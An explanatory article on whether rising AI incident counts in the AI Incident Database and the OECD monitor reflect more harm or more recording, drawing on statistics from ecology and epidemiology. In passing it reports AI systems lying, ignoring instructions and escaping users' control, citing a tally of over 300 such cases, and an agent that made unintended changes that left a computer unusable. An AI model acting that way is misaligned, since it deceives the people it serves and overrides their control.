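# Are AI incidents rising, or only the recording of them? What biodiversity monitoring teaches about uneven reporting

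## What do AI incident databases count?

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system helped cause harm. The idea comes from aviation and computer security, where engineers use shared records of past failures to avoid repeating them. Two of the best-known catalogues are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs with human editors, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles automatically from the news. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) notes that a third, the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), indexes similar public reports by its own methods. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security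 Institute funds, gathers cases in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied or ignored instructions.

The number of entries in AIID and AIM has climbed steeply in recent years. This could be because AI is becoming more harmful, because it is more widely used, or because more people are recording the harm they see. Ecologists have the same difficulty with wildlife records, where sightings of a bird can rise because there are more birds or because more people are looking for them.

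### The terms, and one example

An autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, hit a stone wall on 9 November 2026 after swerving to avoid a large oncoming vehicle. It was the first day of a passenger trial. No one on board was hurt, and the city suspended the service. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as Incident 1825.

The crash is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. The databases define the term differently. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) also includes near harm, where something outside the system averted the damage. If the bus's own sensors had stopped it short of the wall, AIID's editors would usually leave the event out, because a built-in safeguard had prevented the harm. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and classes events that could plausibly lead to harm as *hazards*. A crash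 that a passer-by prevented at the last moment could therefore be an incident in AIID and a hazard in the OECD's AIM.

A *report* is a document that describes an incident, such as the city's notice about the crash. Newspaper stories and the investigation's findings would be further reports of the same incident. The *recorded count* is the number of distinct incidents in a database for a given period, so the Toyooka crash should add one to it no matter how many reports describe it.

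That count depends on three quantities. *Exposure* is the amount of AI use in which harm could occur. For autonomous buses, it might be the distance they drive with passengers. The *harm rate* is the true number of incidents per unit of exposure, such as collisions per million kilometres. The *recording probability* is the chance that an incident is entered in the database. The expected count is the product of the three. Suppose, with invented figures, that autonomous buses drive two million kilometres in a year and have five collisions per million kilometres, and that three in ten collisions reach the database. Then ten collisions happen and the database has three entries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and warn that a raw count mixes all three.

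*Reporting effort* is the work of noticing incidents and of publishing, submitting and cataloguing accounts of them, which raises the recording probability. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the record, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Most of this was easy in Toyooka, where a bus hit a wall in front of witnesses, the bus was clearly autonomous, and the city published a notice giving the time of the crash to the minute. By contrast, a person wrongly refused a loan by a scoring algorithm may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

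### How an event enters the AI Incident Database

An AIID entry starts when a contributor finds a document, usually a news article, and submits its address, title, author, date and full text. An editor then checks whether it describes a specific event, whether an AI system was involved, whether that system helped to cause the outcome, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is good enough. A case fails the causal test if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Other cases fail because there was no harm or credible near harm. If a lawyer catches a fabricated legal citation in a private draft, it is ordinarily a product error, but the same citation in a court filing is an incident. A chatbot outage is excluded, even if thousands of people complain, unless it has a serious consequence such as interrupting emergency care.

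The editor first searches for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new document to it as a further report. If not, the editor creates an incident ID and writes a title, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system. A later lawsuit, recall or regulatory finding about the same event does not get a second ID, so the results of the Toyooka investigation belong under Incident 1825. The editor dates the entry to the event if that date can be established. Otherwise, Atherton and McGregor allow a series of fallback dates, the last of which is the report's publication date.

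These rules keep a widely reported event from being counted more than once, but applying them takes a lot of manual work. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a collection of more than 5,000 reports, annotated by hand on a tight budget.

Some harms are harder to count because they don't divide clearly into incidents. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as one incident or as one per family, and there is no obviously right answer. The same problem arises with disinformation campaigns. The current guide lets editors record a campaign as one incident and also give an ID to an event within it, provided the event is independently documented and useful to find on its own. This is sensible for searching the archive,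 but it makes the unit being counted partly a matter of editorial judgement.

Incident ID numbers don't count incidents either. Editors assign them in the order in which they create entries, and when they merge duplicates, they redirect the retired number to the surviving entry. Editors also add some incidents long after they occurred. According to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, the editors added 148 IDs between May and July 2026. More than 40 of these have incident dates before 2026, including one for a scam dated January 2020. More than a dozen others come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and then worked backwards through the local press. Atherton cautions that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred. The number of IDs added per quarter doesn't measure this either. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January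 2026 had 108 new IDs, 40 fewer than the later quarter, but that is first of all a difference in how many entries the editors created.

### How an event enters the OECD monitor

AIM uses software to select its entries and takes no submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps used since November 2024. The first step uses Event Registry, a news-tracking platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into clusters called events. Each day, AIM retrieves the roughly 1,000 events that carry AI-related tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car".

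A small language model discards the events that seem to have nothing to do with harm. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify every article in the cluster separately, and the majority classification applies. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only potential harm. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles by different outlets. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries most resemble the new one, and a language model checks whether any of them concerns the same event. If none does, the software adds the event to AIM as a new entry.

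AIM collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that anything published later is likely to end up as a separate event. If the Japanese press covered the Toyooka crash on 10 November and investigators explained its cause in January, AIID's editors would record one incident with several reports, while AIM could easily record two incidents. Long-running legal disputes are especially likely to be split this way. On the live list of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns the 2025 settlement in which the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

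Mengesha and colleagues identify another source of surplus entries, which they call composite narratives. These are articles about a pattern across many cases rather than a single event. They searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite narratives and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These numbers are too small to support a trend in either direction, but they show that entries can far outnumber individual cases, at least on a subject that newspapers cover repeatedly.

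A single AIID entry can also represent one death or tens of thousands of conversations. In the same exercise, three of its entries for 2025 were composites, and two of these accounted for nearly all of the estimated 10,000 to 110,000 harms.

The OECD's AIM entry of 29 August 2026, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, is based on a news story about the Loss of Control Observatory's July tally, which exceeded 300 incidents. AIM's classifier labelled the story itself an incident because it described harm that had already happened. This one entry therefore covers several hundred events, any of which may also have their own entries, and a report about rising incidents has added to AIM's incident count.

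The hazard category is even looser. The hazards that AIM dated 2 December 2026 include Elon Musk's warnings in interviews that AI could lead to human extinction, and a talk in which the Greek prime minister cautioned students about deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people). Both fit the OECD's definition if one reads "could plausibly lead to" generously. A total that includes hazards therefore combines speeches about danger with a different kind of event, such as a bus narrowly missing a wall.

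### The yearly figures

In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in AIID. AIM then had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of its entries recorded no actual harm. By 2 December, AIM's combined total of incidents and hazards had reached about 19,565. Much of AIM's sixfold lead in incidents comes from its automated search of the news in many languages. Split events and composites also contribute, but their effect is hard to quantify.

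The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives yearly AIID counts. The count stayed below 100 a year until 2022. It was about 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, the latest full year, which was 55 per cent more than in 2024. The 2023 figure is calculated from the growth rate that the security firm RockCyber quotes from the previous edition of the index.

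None of these totals is final. Stanford HAI notes that the database keeps changing, even for past years. More than 30 of the entries that AIID's editors added between May and July 2026 have incident dates in 2025, which would raise that year's total of 362 by nearly a tenth. The 2024 total is 233 in both editions of the index, so Stanford HAI seems to have compared the first published totals for the two years. That comparison is fair only if the editors were equally far behind both times.

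AIM's monthly figures also rise. They peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. Comparing recent months with the years before November 2024 requires care, because the OECD replaced an older machine-learning method with language models that month and has been reclassifying the older entries to match. The definitions may have changed again since then. The methodology describes three classes of event, but the explanations attached to AIM's entries in late 2026 refer to two more, "complementary information" and "beneficial use".

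Stanford HAI observes that both databases show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a real rise than agreement between independent databases would be, since both depend mainly on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues think the databases' sources probably overlap substantially. If journalists wrote more about AI harm, both counts would rise even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

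Atherton, an editor at AIID, says in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Atherton adds that journalists cover only a fraction of the harm people experience, and that not all of their coverage reaches the database. The OECD describes AIM as a monitor of "media discourse" and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they attract more attention.

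An incident count can be far too low while its growth still exaggerates the growth in harm. The AI Incident Database has 129 more incidents for 2025 than for 2024, but the totals alone don't show how much of that increase came from people using AI more, from AI doing more harm per use, or from more of the harm being recorded.

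## How can recording alone make incidents appear to rise or fall?

Chance can't account for much of the 55 per cent rise in incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database between 2024 and 2025. If incidents reach the database independently of one another, chance would typically move a yearly count of 233 by about 15, but the count rose by 129. Writing the count as a formula helps show what else could explain the rise.

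For a single type of AI use in a single place, the expected recorded count *C* is

*C* = *E* × *h* × *p*

where *E* is exposure, *h* is the harm rate and *p* is the recording probability, so *E* × *h* is the number of incidents that really happen. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the growth in log *C* from one year to the next is the growth in log *E* plus the growth in log *h* plus the growth in log *p*. A 55 per cent rise is 0.44 in natural logarithms, and any three numbers that add up to 0.44 explain it equally well. Apart from the 55 per cent, the figures in this table are invented:

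| Explanation | Exposure | Harm rate | Recording probability | True incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm per use | unchanged | × 1.55 | unchanged | up 55% |
| People use AI more, and it becomes safer | × 3 | × 0.52 | unchanged | up 55% |
| People use AI more, and a smaller share of harm reaches the database | × 3 | unchanged | × 0.52 | up 200% |
| People use AI more, it becomes safer, and a larger share of harm reaches the database | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1.55 | unchanged |

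Waiting for more data doesn't help, because each year adds one count and three unknowns. Finding the trend in true incidents requires outside information about the recording probability, and finding the trend in the harm rate also requires knowing how exposure changed.

Ecologists use nearly the same formula. *Capitalizing on Opportunistic Data for Monitoring Species Relative Abundances* (Giraud, Calenge and colleagues, 2014) models the expected number of sightings as the number of animals at a site, times how easily observers detect and report the species, times the observers' effort. The number of animals corresponds to *E* × *h*, and detectability and effort together correspond to *p*.

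A real database covers many regions, languages and types of AI. Each of these groups, or *strata*, has its own exposure (*E*), harm rate (*h*) and recording probability (*p*), and the total count is the sum of *E* × *h* × *p* over all strata. The rule about adding logarithms holds within each stratum but not for the total, which causes some of the less obvious errors below.

### When the recording probability changes

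Suppose region A has 1,000 incidents in each of two years, and 20 per cent of them reach the database each year. Region B has 1,000 incidents in the first year and 900 in the second. Meanwhile, journalists in region B start to cover AI, and the share of its incidents that reach the database rises from 2 to 6 per cent. The database records 200 + 20 = 220 incidents in the first year and 200 + 54 = 254 in the second. Recorded incidents rise by 15 per cent, even though actual incidents fall by 5 per cent, from 2,000 to 1,900.

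The database includes 13 per cent of all incidents in the second year, up from 11 per cent in the first. The added coverage makes it more useful to someone looking for examples of AI failures, but also creates the false trend.

Something similar may have happened with self-driving cars. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the AI Incident Database recorded slightly more autonomous-vehicle incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a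 surge in press coverage. The increase was small enough to be due to chance, and the database covers other companies too. Still, anyone relying on it would have missed the sharp drop in Cruise's collisions.

Recorded incidents can also fall while true incidents rise. Suppose incidents rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while the share that reaches the database drops from 10 to 6 per cent. The recorded count falls from 100 to 90. In natural logarithms, the rise in incidents adds 0.405 and the drop in recording subtracts 0.511, for a net change of −0.105, or a fall of 10 per cent.

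The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022 than before. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes this to limited data collection rather than a true decline. The paper, a guest post by students on the database's own blog, gives no independent count of incidents for that year, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

A better-documented example comes from cybersecurity. The telecoms company Verizon compiles an annual report on data breaches from cases that police forces, insurers and investigators contribute, and the contributors vary from year to year. In its figures for financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees, confirmed breaches fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 in the following year. But across financial organisations of every size, breaches rose from 927 to 1,300, and in most of these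 cases the size of the organisation was unknown. Mengesha and colleagues, who examined the figures, think the apparent fall is probably noise and a change in contributors.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. An incident has to pass all six, so the recording probability is the product of six pass rates, each measured among the incidents that passed the previous filter. Small changes in these rates therefore compound. If each rate rose by 8 per cent, for instance from 50 to 54 per cent, the recorded count would grow by about 59 per cent with no change in exposure or the harm rate.

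*Detection* means that someone notices the harm. Better monitoring raises the pass rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations of their rules. The pass rate could fall if people check AI's work less carefully as they come to trust it, or if fake voices and videos become too realistic for victims to notice.

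*Attribution* means that someone recognises AI as a cause. This probably becomes more likely as people get used to chatbots and deepfakes and learn to suspect them. It becomes less likely when companies build AI into ordinary products without mentioning it, since a customer may blame the bank's website rather than the model behind it. If people blame AI for something it didn't do and an editor believes them, the database gains an entry for an AI incident that never happened, which the formula doesn't allow for.

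*Recording* means that someone makes a record of the harm and the record survives. Legal duties to keep records increase recording. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after release. Shorter retention periods would reduce recording, as would a shift towards models that people run on their own computers, where no company keeps a log.

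*Disclosure* means that the record reaches someone who reports it. Lawsuits help, because court filings make public what a victim and a company might otherwise have kept between themselves. In the data that Trout and colleagues use, new suits over generative and other advanced AI roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Confidential settlements and companies' fear for their reputations reduce disclosure. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that, since the AI Incident Database's editors began tagging formal public responses in 2023, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had drawn one. New reporting laws may add less to public databases than expected, because, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU and California both require certain companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither requires anyone to publish the reports.

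*Capture* means that the report enters the database. In the AI Incident Database, this depends on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, while most had submitted only one, and that the most active were current or former editors. The count could drop noticeably if one of these people lost interest. It could also rise because some contributors now use keyword alerts, machine translation and language models to find cases in other languages.

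*Scope* means that the report fits the database's definition of an incident. A broader definition raises the count and a narrower one lowers it. The effect of a new classifier, such as the one the OECD introduced in 2024, is hard to predict. Company figures can have the same problem. When Trout and colleagues collected OpenAI's published moderation figures, they found that one bulk action made up more than 80 per cent of the measures the company took on its own initiative in 2024. OpenAI had dropped a feature that let people make shared chats discoverable and automatically removed the existing links. Trout and colleagues left these removals out because they would have outweighed everything else in that year's figure.

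### News attention and news fatigue

Both major databases depend on news reports, so journalists' interest in AI affects several of the filters at once. A journalist looking for AI stories is more likely to recognise AI as a cause, find a victim willing to talk and publish something that an editor or algorithm will select. Chen and colleagues describe a large increase in reports about ChatGPT in 2023, after its release in November 2022. Use of ChatGPT was also growing quickly, so the increase reflects both more attention and more exposure.

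Abraham and colleagues tried to separate changes in deepfake incidents from changes in their recording, using Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of attention. After they allowed for the availability of deepfake software and a trend over time, an increase of one standard deviation in monthly searches went with 88 per cent more recorded incidents, but the estimate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). Even a significant result would leave the direction of cause unclear, because a shocking deepfake also makes people search for the word.

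Media attention can also fade. Chen and colleagues found that coverage of incidents involving robots declined significantly after 2018, while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. They interpret this as a shift in journalists' interests, though they can't rule out that robots caused fewer incidents. A type of failure is most newsworthy when it is new. The first lawyer to file a chatbot's invented citations in court may make national news, but the five-hundredth might not. If incidents of some kind double every year while the share that journalists cover halves, the recorded count stays flat.

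Trout and colleagues expect growing interest in AI to add reports to the AI Incident Database and growing familiarity with AI to reduce them. They suspect, but did not measure, that underreporting "heavily dominates", which would mean that the database understates the growth in harm. Atherton thinks media scrutiny explains part of the rise, which would inflate the count. The two views are compatible if novel harms are getting more coverage and familiar ones less. The total would then partly reflect how many new kinds of failure AI is producing, which can differ greatly from the number of failures.

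### When a constant bias cancels, and when it doesn't

Mengesha and colleagues accept that incident data are badly incomplete, but argue that comparing two periods using the same method cancels out stable biases. This is correct within a single stratum. If *p* is the same in both years, it cancels out of the ratio of the two counts, so the count grows at the same rate as true incidents. This holds even if only 1 per cent of incidents reach the database, although small counts then make the estimate noisy.

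Adding strata together can badly distort the trend when their reporting rates differ, even if each rate stays constant. Suppose that 20 per cent of incidents in region A and 2 per cent in region B reach the database every year. Region A has 1,000 incidents in both years, while region B goes from 1,000 to 3,000. The recorded count rises by 18 per cent, from 220 (200 + 20) to 260 (200 + 60), while the true number of incidents doubles from 2,000 to 4,000.

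The share of all incidents that reach the database falls from 11 to 6.5 per cent because a larger proportion of incidents now happen in the region where recording is poor, even though recording has not become worse in either region. Region A supplies 200 of the first year's 220 records, so the recorded trend gives 91 per cent of the weight to its zero growth and only 9 per cent to Region B's tripling, although half of the first year's incidents happened in Region B.

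The recorded count can also overstate a rise. If incidents had tripled in region A and stayed the same in region B, the count would have risen by 182 per cent, from 220 to 620, while true incidents would still only have doubled.

The general rule, when each stratum's recording probability stays constant, is

growth in the count = true growth + cov(*p*, *g*) / mean(*p*)

Here growth is the second year's figure divided by the first year's, and *g* is the growth in true incidents in each stratum. The covariance measures whether *p* and *g* tend to be high in the same strata. The covariance and the mean both weight each stratum by its number of true incidents in the first year. In the example where region B tripled, true growth is 2, the covariance is −0.09 and the mean recording probability is 0.11, so recorded growth is 2 − 0.82 = 1.18.

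The bias therefore cancels if growth is unrelated to how well each stratum is covered, as when all strata grow at the same rate or have the same recording probability. The count understates the rise if harm grows fastest where coverage is poor, and exaggerates it if harm grows fastest where coverage is good.

Strata can be types of harm as well as places. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. According to the paper, this way of collecting data favours "acute, legally visible, and socially alarming events". A child's growing dependence on a chatbot over many months is much less likely to be recorded than a sudden injury. If slow harms are growing faster than sudden ones, the total will understate the growth in harm even if recording methods don't change.

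Mengesha and colleagues' method gives some protection because they define a narrow question for each analysis instead of using the total count. For example, they ask how many conversations about self-harm between American users and chatbots went badly in a given year. A narrow question covers fewer kinds of incident, so the mix has less room to shift. They recognise that this doesn't remove the problem. Their estimate for all chatbots relies on figures for ChatGPT, and they note that any resulting error matters more as ChatGPT's share of users declines. Their claim about cancelling biases is reasonable for a narrow question with a stable mix of cases, but it doesn't justify inferring a trend from the total number of AI incidents.

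Birdwatchers may prefer woods to farmland, but this does little damage to a comparison between sites if the preference is the same everywhere. Giraud and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when sites contain different proportions of each habitat. They consider the assumption safer for one site over several years, since observers' preferences there are likely to stay the same. That is less reassuring for AI, where the mix of systems in use can change a great deal in a year.

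Recording probabilities also have to be very stable for the bias to cancel. Archaux, Henry and Gimenez (2012), in *When can we ignore the problem of imperfect detection in comparative studies?*, tested ecologists' common belief that "roughly" equal detectability is enough. They simulated surveys of two habitats, each with 50 plots and an average of 50 animals per plot. When the chance of detecting an animal differed by only 4 to 8 percentage points between the habitats, the surveys falsely found a statistically significant difference in numbers 50 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with the usual tolerance of 5 per cent.

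Larger samples made false findings more likely, because a difference in recording is easier to detect in a larger sample. With 100 animals per plot and 100 plots, a gap of 4 percentage points in recording produced a false finding more than 90 per cent of the time. The growth of AI incident databases therefore doesn't protect against this error. If about 10 per cent of AI incidents reach a database, a rise of 4 points to 14 per cent would increase the count by 40 per cent, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

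### Late reports

Recent months nearly always look better than they were, because some reports about them haven't arrived yet. Suppose that 100 incidents from every month eventually reach a database. Fifty arrive in the month they happen, 30 a month later and 20 the month after that. At the end of June, the database looks like this:

| Month of incident | Arrived in the same month | One month later | Two months later | Count so far | Share expected by now | Corrected count |
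|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| May | 50 | 30 | not yet | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| June | 50 | not yet | not yet | 50 | 50% | 100 |

Incidents seem to have halved in two months, though nothing has changed. Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease cases, and their standard correction is *nowcasting*. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* calls the counts received so far a reporting triangle, and nowcasting estimates its missing corner, the reports still to come. In the simplest form, the analyst uses older months, whose reports have all arrived, to work out what share normally arrives within each delay. The analyst then divides each recent count by the share that should have arrived so far. Half of June's reports should have arrived, so its count of 50 becomes 50 / 0.5 = 100.

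This correction works only if the delays stay the same. If 60 of June's incidents had been reported immediately because journalists were working faster, the correction would give 120 and show a false rise. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) therefore uses a model in which delays can change over time. The paper also notes that analysts must assume a maximum delay long enough to cover nearly all reports. Recent incidents are a poor guide to this maximum because those with long delays haven't been reported yet, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

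Nowcasting also magnifies noise. If only a fifth of a month's reports have arrived, the analyst has to multiply the count by five, so the difference between two incidents and three becomes the difference between ten and fifteen. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) steadies its estimates by using the fact that today's infections lead to tomorrow's. AI incidents don't generally cause one another in this way, so past counts are likely to be a weaker guide. The amount of data used also affects accuracy, even when delays are short. New York's health department used the same method for COVID-19 in spring 2020, when the median delay was two days. Its evaluation, *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*, found that estimates based on the last two weeks of data were more accurate than those based on the last three.

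Abraham and colleagues have applied nowcasting to the AI Incident Database. The delay between an incident and a report averaged 170 days for autonomous vehicles. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7 per cent of incidents had a report within four months. They corrected the last four months of deepfake counts, multiplying the most recent by up to five. Without such corrections, deepfakes could seem to be increasing relative to autonomous vehicle incidents in the most recent months only because they are reported sooner.

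They measured delay up to the date of the report. This probably means the publication date, in which case the correction leaves out the time before someone submits the article and an editor catalogues it. That wait can be long. For example, editors added some 2025 incidents in mid-2026.

A simpler approach is to ignore the most recent data. Mengesha and colleagues' software excludes the three months before the analysis date. That should be long enough for most deepfake incidents to be recorded, but probably not for those involving autonomous vehicles.

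The OECD's monitor needs a different correction because delays can inflate its counts for later months as well as undercount incidents in earlier ones. Because of its four-day window, a late article can become a second entry with a later date.

Nowcasting can add only the incidents that will be reported late. If four in five incidents never reach a database, a perfect correction for delay would still count only one in five of all incidents.

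## Which AI incidents get recorded, and which are missed?

Unrecorded AI incidents are much more common in some places and types of AI use than in others. Mengesha and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that spreads on social media, and the company issues a statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes until the lender eventually replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern. Probably only the chatbot's answer will enter a database, even if the credit model harmed far more people.

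### Countries and languages

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, analysed the 905 incidents that the AIAAIC repository contained on 5 May 2024. The United States had 424 of them (46.9 per cent), the United Kingdom 59 (6.5 per cent) and China 53 (5.9 per cent). India, the world's most populous country, had 21 (2.3 per cent).

These shares determine how much each country can affect the trend. If American incidents doubled and nothing else changed, the repository's count would rise by 47 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent if Indian incidents doubled instead.

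The American share could be high because Americans use more AI, because their incidents are more likely to reach the repository, or both. Mengesha and colleagues use an estimate that about 18 per cent of ChatGPT users are in the United States. If all AI use were divided in roughly the same way, the repository would have about four times as many incidents per user from the United States as from the rest of the world. That gap would mean that AI does more harm per user in the United States or that American incidents are more likely to reach the repository.

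This comparison has several weaknesses. The estimate of users is about two years newer than the incident data, and many of the incidents involve cars or facial recognition rather than chatbots. Americans may also use AI more intensively than people elsewhere, which would narrow the gap. But OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the American share of all chatbot users is probably below 18 per cent, which would widen the gap. The repository's country label can refer to where an incident originated or to the place it mainly affected, so some "American" incidents may have harmed people abroad. Better recording probably explains some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

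AIID had no country field when Agarwal and Nene examined it, so they looked at which outlets its reports came from. The most common were the *Guardian*, the *Verge*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *Wired*, *Vice*, Reuters and the BBC, which together supplied 632 reports. All eight publish mainly in English, so a change in how a few English-language newsrooms cover AI could noticeably affect the count. A country can also suddenly appear in the data because one editor starts reading its press, as Kosovo did when Atherton added a cluster of incidents from there in 2026.

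Automated searches can find many incidents that volunteers don't submit. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. These counts exclude duplicates, so the AIAAIC and AIID figures may leave out incidents that AIM also contains.

### A few busy contributors

AIID's 123 named contributors made 84 per cent of its 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each. The other submissions were anonymous. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to come across rather than searching for incidents.

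Submissions are also spread very unevenly among named contributors. Agarwal and Nene found that Atherton submitted 149 of the 657 incidents published by May 2024, or 23 per cent. Four named people together submitted nearly half. Another 25 incidents came from AIAAIC, so the two databases aren't fully independent. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that most of AIID's top contributors come from civil society, and see this as a sign that industry and government have yet to commit to it.

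Suppose a database records 77 incidents a year without one prolific contributor and 100 with that person's help. If the contributor starts on 1 January, the annual count jumps by 30 per cent and then stays level. If they start on 1 July, the count goes from 77 to 88.5 and then to 100, so a single change looks like two years of steady growth, at 15 and 13 per cent. When the contributor leaves, the count falls by 23 per cent.

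The effect is smaller if other people would have submitted some of the same incidents. If they would have submitted half, the contributor's departure would reduce the count by 11.5 per cent. Other people are more likely to notice a fatal crash that made international news than a scam that only a local newspaper covered. Losing a contributor is therefore likely to affect the recording of obscure incidents more than that of famous ones.

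Editors can also create a surge in new entries by clearing a backlog. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, examined the submissions waiting for review and found that many of the links sent without a full report had been there for one to two years. If editors processed them all in one month, new entries would jump that month, but most of the incidents would be dated to earlier years.

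Analysts can check for some of these effects. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a calendar of submissions by contributor, which can show whether a jump in the count began when one person became active.

### Cars, chatbots and systems inside companies

A car crash usually has witnesses, so it is much easier to record than a harmful conversation with a chatbot. In Agarwal and Nene's data, the robotaxi company Cruise was the deployer in 12 AIID incidents and OpenAI in 20. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cruise had only 950 vehicles when it recalled their software after its October 2023 accident. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024. Some of this contrast may reflect a higher risk of harm from each car, but journalists are also much less likely to learn of a private conversation.

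Mengesha and colleagues found 12 AIID entries for 2025 that matched their question about American chatbot conversations on suicide or self-harm. Using OpenAI's published figures, they estimated that chatbots had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million such conversations that year. The gap is large enough that news reports can't be a reliable guide to how common these conversations are. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data instead. Dividing 12 by 4 million wouldn't give a meaningful recording probability, though, because some entries cover many conversations and most bad replies don't lead to a separately identifiable injury.

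Deepfake scams are easier to notice, since the victims lose money, but it is often unclear which AI system the scammers used. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies AIID's entries, the most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos, and the developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents. But Richards and colleagues found that both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5 per cent of incidents in March 2025. Different methods may explain the discrepancy, or anonymous deepfakes may have become a larger part of the database. When the system is unknown, analysts can't compare the number of incidents with the number of people using it.

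Failures inside companies are even harder to observe. Agarwal and Nene found that media, entertainment, sport and the arts made up 21.3 per cent of AIAAIC's incidents, compared with 4.4 per cent for banking and financial services. They think infrastructure such as telecoms and electricity is underrepresented, but accept that incidents may be less frequent there.

Incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and code editors, are also difficult to investigate from public databases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent that made unintended changes to a user's computer and left it unusable. Explaining such an incident requires the agent's activity logs, which public databases rarely contain because the logs can include sensitive information. If the same thing happened on a company's network, only the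 company's staff might know that an AI agent was responsible.

Paeth and colleagues point out that harm to society as a whole may be impossible to observe in any one person. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies no more than three AIID incidents in any year from 2015 to 2025 as socioeconomic and environmental harms. Allmendinger and colleagues used the same categories but found at least 158 incidents in just three subcategories of these harms: concentration of power, harm to employment, and the economic or cultural devaluation of human work. They searched three databases and may also have classified incidents more generously. How rare these harms appear therefore depends partly on which databases researchers search and how they classify the incidents.

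### What companies tell investors

Companies could report many of these incidents themselves, but rarely do so publicly. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which companies must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into a list of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. In 6,771 of them, no SEC-registered company had provided or deployed the AI system, so these filings couldn't have covered most incidents.

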